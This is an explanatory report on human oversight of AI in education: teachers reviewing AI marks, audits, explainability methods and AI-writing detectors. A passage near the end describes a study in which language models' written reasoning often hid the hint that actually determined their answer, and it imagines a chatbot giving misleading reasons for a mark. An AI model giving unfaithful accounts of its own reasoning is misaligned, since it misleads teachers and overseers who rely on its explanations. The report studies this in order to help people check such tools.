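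Without feedback, people working with an AI performed 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, they performed 0.12 better, though neither estimate differed clearly from zero. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the combination was clearly worse, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback it was +0.30, but this estimate rests on only 24 results and its uncertainty range is −0.18 to 0.48. No study had randomly assigned feedback to only some participants, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

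Even so, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that teachers will struggle to get better at reviewing AI marks. A teacher who accepts a wrong essay mark usually won't find out unless the student complains. A counsellor might learn years later that a student with a low risk score dropped out, but by then the district may have changed the software. Schools that want reviewers to improve will have to provide the feedback themselves.

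### What reviewers do with AI marks

In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), twelve university students and researchers with marking experience had 20 minutes to check AI marks on 82 answers to questions in programming or psychology. That is less than 15 seconds per answer. They were told to oversee the system and to think about how they would do the job in future. Most tried to mark every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's, but found they couldn't finish, and one said that "you still had to read everything."

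Workshop participants found the work slow and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored, and one who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about only ever taking points away. Another found it more satisfying to look for students whom a harsh AI mark might fail. On reflection, the groups wanted to check fewer answers, starting with borderline marks, unusual answers, zero or full marks, and cases where the AI had little confidence. Faas and colleagues collected experiences and interface ideas but didn't count the errors people caught, so the workshops can't show whether this selective approach works better. They do suggest that a school needs to give teachers a more specific task than "overseeing" AI marks, because otherwise teachers will probably go back to marking the answers themselves.

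Marking staff in the UK ran into the same difficulty. Jisc, a nonprofit that supplies digital services to colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot of AI marking in 2025 and required a person to oversee any use of it. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, 38 institutions took part. In Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Tom Moule describes a risk that staff glance at the work and the AI's feedback, then click "next". This follows from the purpose of the tool rather than from laziness, since it is hard to see what work the AI saves a marker who still has to read everything closely.

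Moule told Times Higher Education that the benefit of AI marking might be richer and faster feedback instead of saved time (*Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds*, 2026). That may be a good reason to use AI, but a school that bought the software to reduce workload would be disappointed, and its managers may be tempted to cut the checking.

Jisc also warns of "unintentional steering", in which the AI's comments influence a marker who believes she is judging for herself. When marks are on a scale, hers could drift towards the AI's suggested score. If the AI suggests 70, for example, she might give 66 to an essay that she would otherwise have given 62. Jisc relies on participants' reports, which are weak evidence here because a marker can't easily tell what mark she would have given without the AI.

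An experiment can measure how far teachers' marks drift towards the AI's suggestions by giving teachers the same essays with randomly raised or lowered suggestions. If the essays average 66 with a suggestion of 70 and 62 with a suggestion of 60, a 10-point difference in the suggestion has moved the marks by 4 points, a drift of 40%. Any consistent bias in the AI then passes partly into the final marks. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, the AI's totals were on average 0.68 marks higher than the human marker's, even though the AI had detailed marking schemes. With a drift of 40%, reviewed marks would be about 0.27 too high. The AI's totals and the human marker's had a correlation of 0.97, so even a very high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

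The best evidence from school classrooms comes from a seven-week pilot in Washington state in spring 2025, which Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*. Nineteen teachers used the Colleague AI platform to set assessments, and their students submitted 936 pieces of work. In the median case, the AI marked 92% of the submitted work. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) covers the same pilot, so it isn't independent confirmation. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

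The teachers distrusted the scores. The AI marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment worth 10 points, and it took off points for things that weren't in the marking scheme. The teachers thought better of the written comments, but were divided. Of the 13 who returned the survey, weighted equally, 57% said the feedback was clear and useful to someone, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% said it was incorrect or misleading. Some students also asked their English teacher whether a mark was accurate, because the comments were full of praise but the score was low.

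These teachers said that they kept the final decision, and they noticed some errors. But a mark out of 20 on a 10-point task is much easier to notice than a plausible 7 for an essay that deserves a 6. Tian and colleagues don't report how often teachers changed a mark or how many wrong marks they missed. The teachers were also volunteers in a study that asked them every week how well the software was working, so they probably paid it more attention than a busy colleague would.

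### Green's argument that oversight can legitimise a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He cites evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, which is to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding their own. If that is right, he argues, requiring human oversight doesn't remove the harm those mistakes cause, but it does make the algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks its outputs. Vendors and agencies can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

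Suppose parents complain that placement software puts too many able children in general maths, and the district replies that a teacher approves every placement. If teachers catch only a third of the software's mistakes, most of the misplaced children stay where they are. The reply may still end the argument, whereas a district that couldn't cite teacher approval might have had to fix or drop the software.

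Green proposes instead that the institution justify the system before using it. The institution would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that evidence supports its planned oversight. The public would then review this justification and approve or reject it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people catch some errors reliably. Reviewers in Baltimore County needed two minutes to see that the gun detector's alert was false, but they had a picture that showed the mistake. A counsellor given a wrong risk score has nothing comparable to look at. A teacher's involvement also has value beyond accuracy, since she can hear a student's side and answer to parents. These benefits are reasons to involve her but not to use the software, and a district that keeps her for those reasons can't also cite her as its protection against inaccurate placements.

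A small district can't run a scientific study before every purchase, but it could take 100 of last year's essays, have two teachers agree on the marks, and see how many of the tool's mistakes other teachers catch. By Green's argument, an institution that relies on human review has to show that it works, which seems fair given how badly reviewers have done in experiments. The argument doesn't show that review always fails. The procedures below are meant to improve review, but the evidence for them is uneven.

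### Judging first and comparing marks

If a teacher writes down her own mark before she sees the AI's, the AI can't influence that mark, and any difference between the two gives her a specific reason to reread the essay. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in a 2021 experiment with 199 people on a nutrition task. They found that "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's advice, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least, so teachers may skip the step if they are free to do so.

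In the Jisc pilot, some markers used a lighter version, called dual marking. The marker reads the student's work and notes its overall quality and the points that stand out before seeing the AI's draft feedback. She then gives the tool her notes on both the work and the draft, and it produces a second draft. The AI checks the detailed criteria and writes up the feedback. Jisc considers the approach successful, again based on what participants said. Dual marking gives the marker a clearer job than the vague instruction to oversee, but notes protect her less than a mark would, because "good structure, thin evidence" could describe either a 62 or a 66.

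In full parallel marking, the teacher and the AI both mark every essay, and another teacher settles the disagreements. This could beat ordinary review, judging by the figures for Chen's tutors working alone. In every 20 replies, a tutor and the AI would disagree on about six, with the AI wrong on two of these and the tutor on four. If a third person settled all six correctly, 18 of the 20 final decisions would be right, compared with 14 for tutors who saw the AI's label first. The third person would make mistakes too, so the number of correct decisions would be at most 18.

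The tutor and the AI both make the two remaining errors, so comparing their answers can never reveal them. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has well-documented gains. The judgements must be independent because some of the useful disagreements disappear if the tutor sees the AI's answer first.

ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, recommends something similar for universities, where a large gap between the AI's mark and the human marker's could send an essay for further review. Its researchers think a person should always decide the final mark. Parallel marking saves no marking time, however, since a teacher still marks everything. It makes most sense for a final exam or another decision that would deserve two markers anyway, with the AI as the cheaper of the two.

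### Choosing which marks to review

When a teacher can't read everything, she can read the work where errors are most likely or would do most harm. The workshop participants thought of this themselves. How well it works depends on how closely the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. In the earlier example, 12 of 120 essays have badly wrong marks and the teacher has time to read 26. A random 26 would include two or three of the wrong marks. If she read the 26 essays with the lowest confidence scores and they included half of the wrong marks, she would find six. If the scores were meaningless, she would do no better than with a random sample.

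A teacher who checks only the essays that the AI marked with low confidence would miss every wrong mark that came with high confidence. A sensible teacher might read 20 low-confidence essays and six chosen at random from the rest. She should also ask the vendor for evidence that low confidence goes with more errors in essays like her students'.

Marking errors are more likely to harm students near a grade boundary. An error of two thirds of a mark can change the grade of a student just below an A, but not of one in the middle of the B range. The teacher can find borderline students from the marks alone, without trusting any confidence score. If the AI tends to mark too high, she needs to check students just above each boundary as well as those just below, although only those just below have a reason to complain.

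Checking only the total mark isn't enough when the marks for each criterion matter. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which AI and human totals were fairly close on average, but marks for individual criteria differed considerably. An essay could get the right total with too much credit for argument and too little for evidence, and the student would then work on the wrong thing.

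### Random audits and planted errors

A school that reviews only the riskiest cases learns little about the rest, so it also needs a random audit. Someone re-marks a random sample without seeing the AI's mark or the first reviewer's decision, then compares the results. The audit corrects only the marks in the sample, but it lets the school estimate how many errors remain and decide whether to re-mark the whole set or stop using the tool.

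Small audits can easily miss occasional bad marks, as the 120 essays showed, but they are much better at revealing a consistent bias. If the AI's marks and the teacher's typically differ by about one mark in either direction, an average difference of 0.68 across 30 essays would stand out clearly. No single essay would look wrong, so a teacher reviewing them one by one could easily miss the bias for years.

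A school can test how well a reviewer catches mistakes by planting errors among the AI's suggestions. For example, a department head could include ten deliberately wrong marks in the 120 suggested marks a teacher reviews, then count how many she changes. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. This method measures the share of wrong suggestions a reviewer catches, which is the quantity that matters most here. It may also keep reviewers alert, because there is always something to find. Telling the teacher afterwards which errors she missed also gives her feedback that marking normally lacks.

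The case for planting errors rests more on reasoning and on practice in other fields than on trials with teachers. If a teacher catches three of ten planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A department that pools results from five teachers, with 15 caught out of 50, can narrow this to between 18% and 45%. That is enough to show that review isn't working, but not to rank the teachers. The school should tell staff that it plants errors, correct every one before students see their marks, and never plant them where a miss could hurt someone, as with a weapons alert. If teachers suspect that managers will use the results against them, they'll start changing marks to be safe, and under-reliance on the AI will rise.

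### Limits on caseload

These procedures can work only if the reviewer has time for them. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, estimates that a lecturer who sets a 1,500-word essay for 50 students and writes 200 words of feedback on each must read and write 85,000 words in total. At 240 words a minute, reading the essays alone takes more than five hours. The workload that makes AI marking appealing also puts pressure on lecturers to approve its marks without checking them.

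Laux and Ruschemeier list workload and tiredness among the likely causes of automation bias, and note that the school controls the workload. But having more time doesn't guarantee good review. The tutors in Chen's study spent longest on replies with explanations, and they accepted more of the AI's mistakes when those explanations were in words. Limiting caseloads makes careful review possible, but teachers still need a procedure for using the time.

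The simplest way to set a limit on reviews is to time a few careful ones and divide the time available by the average. If a careful review of one essay takes a little over six minutes and the school allows an hour, the teacher can review nine essays out of 50. The school can give her more time, use the hour for a random sample, or let her mark fewer assignments. If it chooses the sample, it should tell students that the AI marked most of the essays and that a teacher will re-mark any of them on request.

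## What explainability should mean for a teacher without technical training

When Chen and colleagues added written reasons to an AI's suggestions, the tutors in their experiment accepted more of its mistakes. A reason helps a teacher review a recommendation only if she can use it to tell when the recommendation is wrong. Much of what vendors call explanation doesn't let her do that.

Suppose an early-warning system uses the invented dropout formula above, whose only inputs are absences and failed courses. A ninth-grade girl with 20 absences and two failed courses scores 0.60, and the district flags every student above 0.50. Her teacher, who has never studied statistics, has to decide whether to refer her to the counsellor.

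### Reasons for an output and reasons for a decision

*Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) defines four terms that people often confuse. It was written for the European Digital Education Hub, an online community that the European Commission set up for people who work in education.

Transparency means people can get information about a system, including its data, its purpose and how developers built and tested it. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand how the model works. Explainability is the ability to give users reasons for a particular output, and understandability is how far those reasons make sense to those users.

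The district would be transparent if it published the formula and said which former students' records it came from. The formula is interpretable, at least to a maths teacher, because it has only two inputs. The system would be explainable if the teacher's screen showed "20 absences and two failed courses". She might still not understand this if she didn't know whether excused absences count.

Bellas and colleagues class most teachers as "AI novices", along with students and hospital patients. The label fairly describes their technical knowledge, but a teacher probably knows far more about her students than an AI system's developers do. A good explanation gives her something to compare with that knowledge.

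None of the four terms covers justification, meaning here the reasons a decision is right. (Bellas and colleagues use "justification of choices" more narrowly, to mean a teacher's reasons for using a particular AI tool.) Suppose a marking tool gives an essay 6 out of 10 because essays with short sentences got low marks in its training data. That explains the output, but it doesn't justify the mark, since short sentences can be good ones. A teacher might read the same essay, find that it never answers the question, and so have the sound justification she needs to defend a 6. She also needs the tool's explanation so that she can judge the tool.

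### The teacher's six questions

An output is explained to a teacher when she can correctly answer six questions about it in her own words. By this definition, the same screen may explain a score to one teacher but not to her colleague.

| Question | Answer for the flagged girl | Error it lets the teacher catch |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output measure? | The chance that she will drop out | Treating the score as a measure of ability, effort or need |
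| How certain is it? | Of 100 students with this score, about 60 drop out and 40 don't | Treating a likely outcome as settled |
| What counted for this student? | 20 absences and two failed courses | Relying on a wrong or outdated record |
| What did the system leave out? | Everything else, including why she was absent | Missing a fact that matters, or counting one twice |
| What would change the result? | With 15 absences or fewer, she would not be on the list | Giving weight to a flag that depends on one doubtful fact |
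| How can I check it? | Look at the attendance register, ask her other teachers, talk to her | Accepting a claim that nobody has compared with other evidence |

The teacher might remember that the girl spent eight of those 20 days on an orchestra trip, which the office recorded as absences. With 12 absences, her score is 0.44 and the flag disappears. The teacher could find this mistake only because the explanation gave the number of days rather than a label such as "attendance concerns".

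Knowing what the system left out helps a teacher decide when to adjust its score. If the score ignores the family's recent eviction, she has reason to worry more than she would from the score alone. If it already includes family income, she shouldn't count poverty a second time, as a counsellor using Wisconsin's dropout scores could easily have done.

An explanation that includes a confidence figure has to make clear what the figure means. Bellas and colleagues give an example explanation that reports 86% confidence in a recommendation, but a teacher couldn't tell from it whether 86 of 100 such recommendations help the student or whether the student has an 86% chance of lacking the skill.

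Some of the six answers are the same for every student, so a school can explain once what the score means and what it ignores. The flag has to show what counted and what would change the result, because these differ for each student. For a maths exercise that takes half a minute, the teacher only needs to be able to answer the questions about the rule that chooses the exercises, not about each exercise.

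### Explanations that fail the test

A vendor could give the teacher a completely accurate list of 200 inputs and their weights. The list would be transparent and faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the output, but she still couldn't say what counted in the girl's case. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites research suggesting that people can handle only about five to nine things at once.

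The weights would mislead the teacher even if the list were short. In the two-input formula, a failed course has a weight of 0.9 and an absence a weight of 0.08, so a failed course seems to matter about 11 times as much. Yet the girl's two failed courses add 1.8 to z, the total that the formula turns into a score, and her 20 absences add almost as much, 1.6. The teacher needs a short list of these contributions, largest first, and a rough total for the inputs left off it.

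Fluent reasons can be worse than a long list because they are easy to accept. A chatbot might write that an essay got a 6 because "the claims lack evidence" when the mark depended on the essay's length. The teacher could test this by adding good evidence, keeping the length the same and submitting the essay again. She would need several tries because chatbots may mark the same essay differently each time. If the mark never rises, the stated reason probably didn't produce it. The comment may still be good advice for the student, but the teacher can't use it to judge whether the tool marks short essays unfairly.

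*XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* (Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, 2026) connects this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a coherent explanation makes people feel they understand more than they do. Asking a teacher the six questions tests her understanding better than asking whether she found the explanation clear.

A short, faithful explanation can still be easy to misread as a statement about causes. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who concluded that they needed less care could have killed some of them. Similarly, students who get daily reading support might have low risk scores because the support works, so a school that withdrew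 it because of those scores would make the same mistake.

The answer to "What would change the result?" is especially easy to misread in this way. It is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ for the output to change. With only fifteen absences, the girl would not have been on the list. That doesn't mean that driving her to school would keep her from dropping out, because her absences may be a symptom of something else.

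### AI-writing detectors

An AI-writing detector typically gives a teacher a percentage, but its meaning varies between products. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that the software flags as likely AI-generated, while GPTZero's is the likelihood that AI produced the work. A score of 60% on a 1,000-word essay could therefore mean that 600 words were flagged or that there is a 60% chance AI produced the essay.

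In September 2025, a teacher at a Maryland high school sent 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz a screenshot from a detector that showed a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment. The assignment included a description of the music she listens to. If that probability was accurate, the work was more than twice as likely to be her own. Ostovitz denied using AI and messaged the teacher to ask them to try another detector, but she got no reply and received a lower grade. The teacher later met with her mother and said they hadn't seen Ostovitz's message. After the meeting, the teacher no longer believed she had used AI. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

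Detectors may mistake human writing for AI writing less often than her case suggests. Mike Perkins, an academic-integrity researcher, told NPR that the tools are "not fit for purpose", but some recent tests of two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, found very few false alarms on writing that was certainly human. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on application essays for an American master's program. It flagged almost none of those from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false alarms from either detector on 200 human-written texts.

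Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, got less reassuring results when they tested abstracts of published research:

| Texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–2015 abstracts polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025 abstracts polished by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
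| AI rewrites disguised by a "humanizer" program | 1.5–3.4% | about 4% |

Some of the flags on recent originals may be correct, because some of the researchers may have used AI. Still, Pangram flagged 26.6% of the theology abstracts and only 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts. Scores also tended to be higher for texts with more long words and more academic words, so a student who writes formally may have reason to worry about being flagged.

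The polished abstracts matter more for schools. Researchers did the work and wrote the first drafts, and an AI then improved the prose, probably beyond correcting the grammar. A high score may therefore show that AI changed the wording, but not whose ideas they are. If a school allows AI for polishing, the detector can't distinguish permitted help from cheating. It will also miss most students who cheat and then use a humanizer.

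These tests also can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. A detector that produces none in 200 texts could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a school that checked 5,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 75. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*, Pangram claims a rate of 0.0041%, or about one false flag in 24,000 essays. That is the company's own figure, and the company acknowledges in its technical report that the model's predictions are partly a black box.

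Evidence is mixed on whether AI detectors make more errors on writing by students who learned English later. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by HEPI, a British higher-education think tank, says error rates are highest for these students and argues that no single accuracy figure fits every tool and sample. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken English tests, but they studied adults applying for a master's degree, who may write differently from a fourteen-year-old learning English.

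A teacher may want to check an AI detector's flag with a second detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found that they disagreed on 118. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt a flag, but agreement is weaker evidence because both detectors may react to the same formal style.

A dispute at Adelphi University in New York that became a legal matter shows the limits of a score. A history professor gave Orion Newby, a first-year student with learning disabilities, a zero for an essay that Turnitin had rated 100% AI-generated. Turnitin's percentage measures how much of the text looked AI-generated, not how likely the rating is to be correct. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* notes that the violation report gave no details of how the software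 reached that score. Newby said he had worked with tutors, including one from the university's support program, and two other detectors rated the essay as human-written.

In January 2026, a judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newsday reports that she called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", partly because the official who decided the case had not considered the other two detectors. That official had also ruled on his appeal. The judge criticized the university's procedure and reasoning, so the case doesn't show how often Turnitin is wrong.

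The professor had also relied on his own impression that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any college student. Teachers should be careful with such impressions. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge whether a person or AI had written essays, and used GPTZero's labels as the answer key. Given one AI essay and one human essay chosen at random, the officers would have ranked the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. A teacher who knows a student's earlier work may do better.

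John Grady, who teaches English near Cleveland, looks for evidence beyond the AI detector's score. If GPTZero scores an essay above 50%, he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student worked and how much they changed. If he finds little sign of work, he asks the student about it. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it. The score gives him a reason to check, but he can evaluate only the revision history and the student's account. A school that can't get such evidence shouldn't punish a student based on a detector's score.

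### Tested accuracy or readable models

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from breast-cancer patients, based on a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London thinks that when people understand causes poorly, they should trust careful tests over plausible theories. He also points out that doctors' own judgements are often opaque, so it is unfair to reject software for being opaque.

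Nobody fully understands why students drop out, and a teacher may come up with her explanation for a mark only after giving it. If an opaque screening tool found 90 of 100 children with a reading disorder and one that teachers could understand found 80, choosing the second would leave ten more children without help.

But London's argument depends on testing that schools rarely see. He wants developers to test a system for the exact task, on varied real-world data and against current practice, and then to keep auditing it. A vendor's accuracy figure from another district is well below that standard. Even excellent test results mainly help with the question about certainty. A teacher couldn't learn from them that the office had recorded an orchestra trip as eight absences.

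Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand directly, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She argues that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, so an added explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which.

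Readable models also make missing information and bad data easier to notice. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret model that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It leaves out how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their data, compared with about a third if the model needed only 40 facts.

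Rudin disputes the common belief, repeated by Bellas and colleagues, that readable models must be less accurate. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, and that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Attendance and course records are data of this kind, but essays are not. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck note that simple models tend to mark essays less accurately because they miss qualities such as argument and coherence. A readable model can also contain an unfair rule, and a teacher may mistake a pattern in it for a cause, which is one of London's worries.

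For risk scores and placements, Rudin's position seems the better starting point. A district should ask for a readable model and accept an opaque one only if the vendor shows, on that district's past records, that it makes meaningfully fewer mistakes. For essay marks and images, London's tests matter more, and the teacher can read the essay or look at the picture herself. Buyers should know that both London and Rudin doubt that a plausible explanation added afterwards shows why a system produced its output.

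### When a student, parent or head teacher asks

The flagged girl will want to know why her teacher wants to talk to her and what happens next. The teacher can mention the absences and failed courses, ask what has been going on, and invite her to correct the record. Telling her she has a 60% chance of dropping out could discourage her, but if she asks whether software flagged her, the teacher should answer honestly. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck say that students need explanations they can act on, but warn that some explanations encourage superficial changes. For example, a student who learns that longer essays get higher marks may just write more words.

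Her parents may care more about who can see the flag, how long it stays on her record, who decides what to do about it and how they can object. They need a person's name as well as the reasons for the score. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle some families to some of this information.

The head teacher needs figures about the whole system, such as how many of last year's flags were false, whether they fell more often on some groups, how many dropouts the system missed, and whether the help worked. Good figures don't prove that the school treated this girl fairly, so the head still needs to be able to look into her case. The three answers can differ in detail but must not contradict one another.

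For the girl's teacher, an explanation could read like this:

> The early-warning software estimates a 60% chance that this student will drop out. About 60 of every 100 students with this score do. The score is based on her 20 absences and two failed courses, which count about equally. It doesn't take into account why she was absent, how she is doing now or anything at home, and it doesn't show what would help her. We flag students above 50%, so she would not be flagged if she had 15 absences or fewer, or only one failed course. Before you decide anything, we ask that you check the attendance register, ask her other teachers about the failed courses and talk to her. If a record is wrong or you disagree with the flag, Ms Ortiz in the counselling office can correct the record or remove the flag.

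## How explanations are produced and what teachers do with them

The explanation for the flagged girl was easy to write because her score came from a formula with only two inputs. Many systems combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow by reading the formula. Their makers add a second program to work out an explanation, or have a language model write one. The method affects what a teacher can learn from the explanation and whether it is true.

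| Method | What a teacher might see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The rule or formula that produced the score | The model may be less accurate |
| Feature contributions | "Absences raised the score most, then a failed course" | Another method may give a different list |
| Counterfactual | "Without the failed course, there would be no flag" | It looks like advice |
| Similar past cases | "Of the 20 most similar former students, 8 left" | Someone chose what counts as similar |
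| Rubric evidence | Sentences from the essay beside the mark for each criterion | The tool may have picked them after setting the mark |
| Reasons written by a language model | A fluent paragraph | The reasons may have had no effect on the mark |

### One dropout score in log-odds

Suppose a model gives a tenth-grade boy a 40% chance of dropping out, and his district flags everyone above 30%. The model adds up its inputs in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

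log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of dropping out. An average student in this invented district has a 10% chance, which means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.2. The boy's record moves him away from that starting point:

| | Contribution | Running total | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | | −2.2 | 10% |
| Absences | +0.9 | −1.3 | 21% |
| A failed course | +0.8 | −0.5 | 38% |
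| A school move | +0.3 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Reading scores | −0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |

Each contribution depends on how far the student differs from the average. If each absence has a weight of 0.06 and he has 15 more absences than average, his absences contribute 0.9. If he had an average number of absences, they would contribute nothing, however large the weight.

The contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. For an otherwise average student, a failed course would raise the chance from 10% to 20%. For this boy, who also has the absences and the school move, it raises the chance from 23% to 40%. A screen that showed "failed course: +17%" would be correct for him but wrong for most other students. Listing the contributions in order of size avoids this problem.

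### SHAP and LIME

In a readable model like this one, the contributions come straight from the formula. For an opaque model, software has to estimate them by running the model many times. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players whose efforts depend on one another. It adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one changes the prediction when added, and averages those changes for each input.

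Suppose an opaque model gives the boy the same 40%, but it treats absences and a failed course as much worse together than apart. His absences alone would add 0.4 and the failed course alone 0.3, while the two together add 1.7. The absences add 0.4 if they are counted first and 1.4 (1.7 minus 0.3) if they are counted after the failed course. The average is 0.9, and the same calculation gives the failed course 0.8.

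The teacher would therefore see the same list as before, although the two models behave differently. Removing the failed course from the opaque model lowers the total by 1.3, which leaves a 15% chance, whereas she would get 23% by subtracting 0.8. Someone has to run an opaque model again with that input changed to find out what it would do without the failed course.

SHAP usually works from a sample of the possible input combinations because there are too many to try. Four inputs have 16 combinations, but 40 have more than a trillion.

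LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the student's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. By default it lists at most ten inputs, which is short enough for a teacher to read, but an input that LIME leaves out may still have affected the score.

### Why passing the course might not keep him in school

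In the readable model, the boy's log-odds would be −1.2 without the failed course. That is a 23% chance, below the 30% threshold, so he would not be on the list. This counterfactual explanation is correct, but it isn't the only one. Average attendance would also remove the flag, by lowering his chance to 21%. Taking away the school move would not be enough, because his chance would still be 33%. If a program shows only the failed course, the teacher may not know that there was another equally good explanation.

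Some counterfactual programs look for several answers. DiCE, for example, looks for a varied set of small changes that would each reverse the prediction. The search can be slow. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) applied counterfactual methods to a complex model of online students and needed about 30 minutes of computing time per student. At that speed, a district with 1,000 students would need about 500 hours.

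None of these answers shows that passing the course would prevent the boy from dropping out. Failing a course may have caused some former students to leave, perhaps because they no longer had enough credits to graduate on time. Others may have both failed and left because of something else, such as a night job or an illness. If the boy works nights, a tutor might help him pass algebra, but he might still drop out because of the job.

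If the school changed his grade to a pass, his score would drop to 23% and the flag would disappear, but nothing else in his life would change. To learn whether helping students pass keeps them in school, a district could offer tutoring by lottery to half of those who had failed a course and compare how many in each half graduate.

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) interviewed university teachers about explanations of predictions of which students would pass a course. The teachers struggled with the idea that time spent on videos could be important for predicting who passes without being a reason they pass.

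### Similar students and quoted sentences

Anyone can understand a list of similar past cases. "Of the 20 former students with the most similar records, 8 left" also makes the uncertainty plain, since 12 stayed. But somebody had to decide that two students with 20 absences are alike even if one was ill and the other was avoiding a bully. Unless the model itself predicts from similar cases, the list is separate evidence about the boy and doesn't show how the model reached 40%. In a small school, staff might also recognise the former students.

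There is little evidence that explanations by example help people catch mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier fact-checking research in which such explanations did little to help people judge whether claims were true.

An essay-marking tool can put sentences from the student's work beside each criterion. If it gives 2 out of 4 for use of evidence and quotes two sentences, the teacher can check that the sentences are in the essay and decide whether they deserve a higher mark. She can do this even if the tool picked the quotations after setting the mark. Quotations help less when the tool has overlooked something. If it takes off marks because the essay has no counterargument, there is no sentence to quote, and she has to read the essay to check.

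Finding out which sentences affected the mark takes a different kind of test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that delete, hide or replace words and measure how much the output changes. A teacher can try a rough version by removing the quoted sentences and resubmitting the essay. These methods can miss words that matter only in combination, much as a list of contributions did not show the link between absences and the failed course.

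### Reasons written by a language model

Sun separates faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness, which are easy to confuse with it. A reason is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and useful if it helps the reader with the task. A chatbot's comment that an essay lacks evidence can be plausible and useful but still unfaithful, if the mark depended on the essay's length.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested the faithfulness of language models' written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse,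 but the result shows that even long step-by-step reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

The same could happen when a teacher asks a chatbot to mark an essay and mentions that the student usually gets a B. The chatbot might give the essay a B and cite three sensible reasons about its structure without mentioning her comment. She can check whether the comment affected the mark by submitting the essay several times with and without it and comparing the marks.

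If a vendor advertises faithful explanations, a school should ask how the vendor tested them. Part of Sun's work examines whether existing tests of faithfulness are reliable for step-by-step reasoning, so a good score on one may not prove that the explanations are faithful.

### Five methods, one model, different reasons

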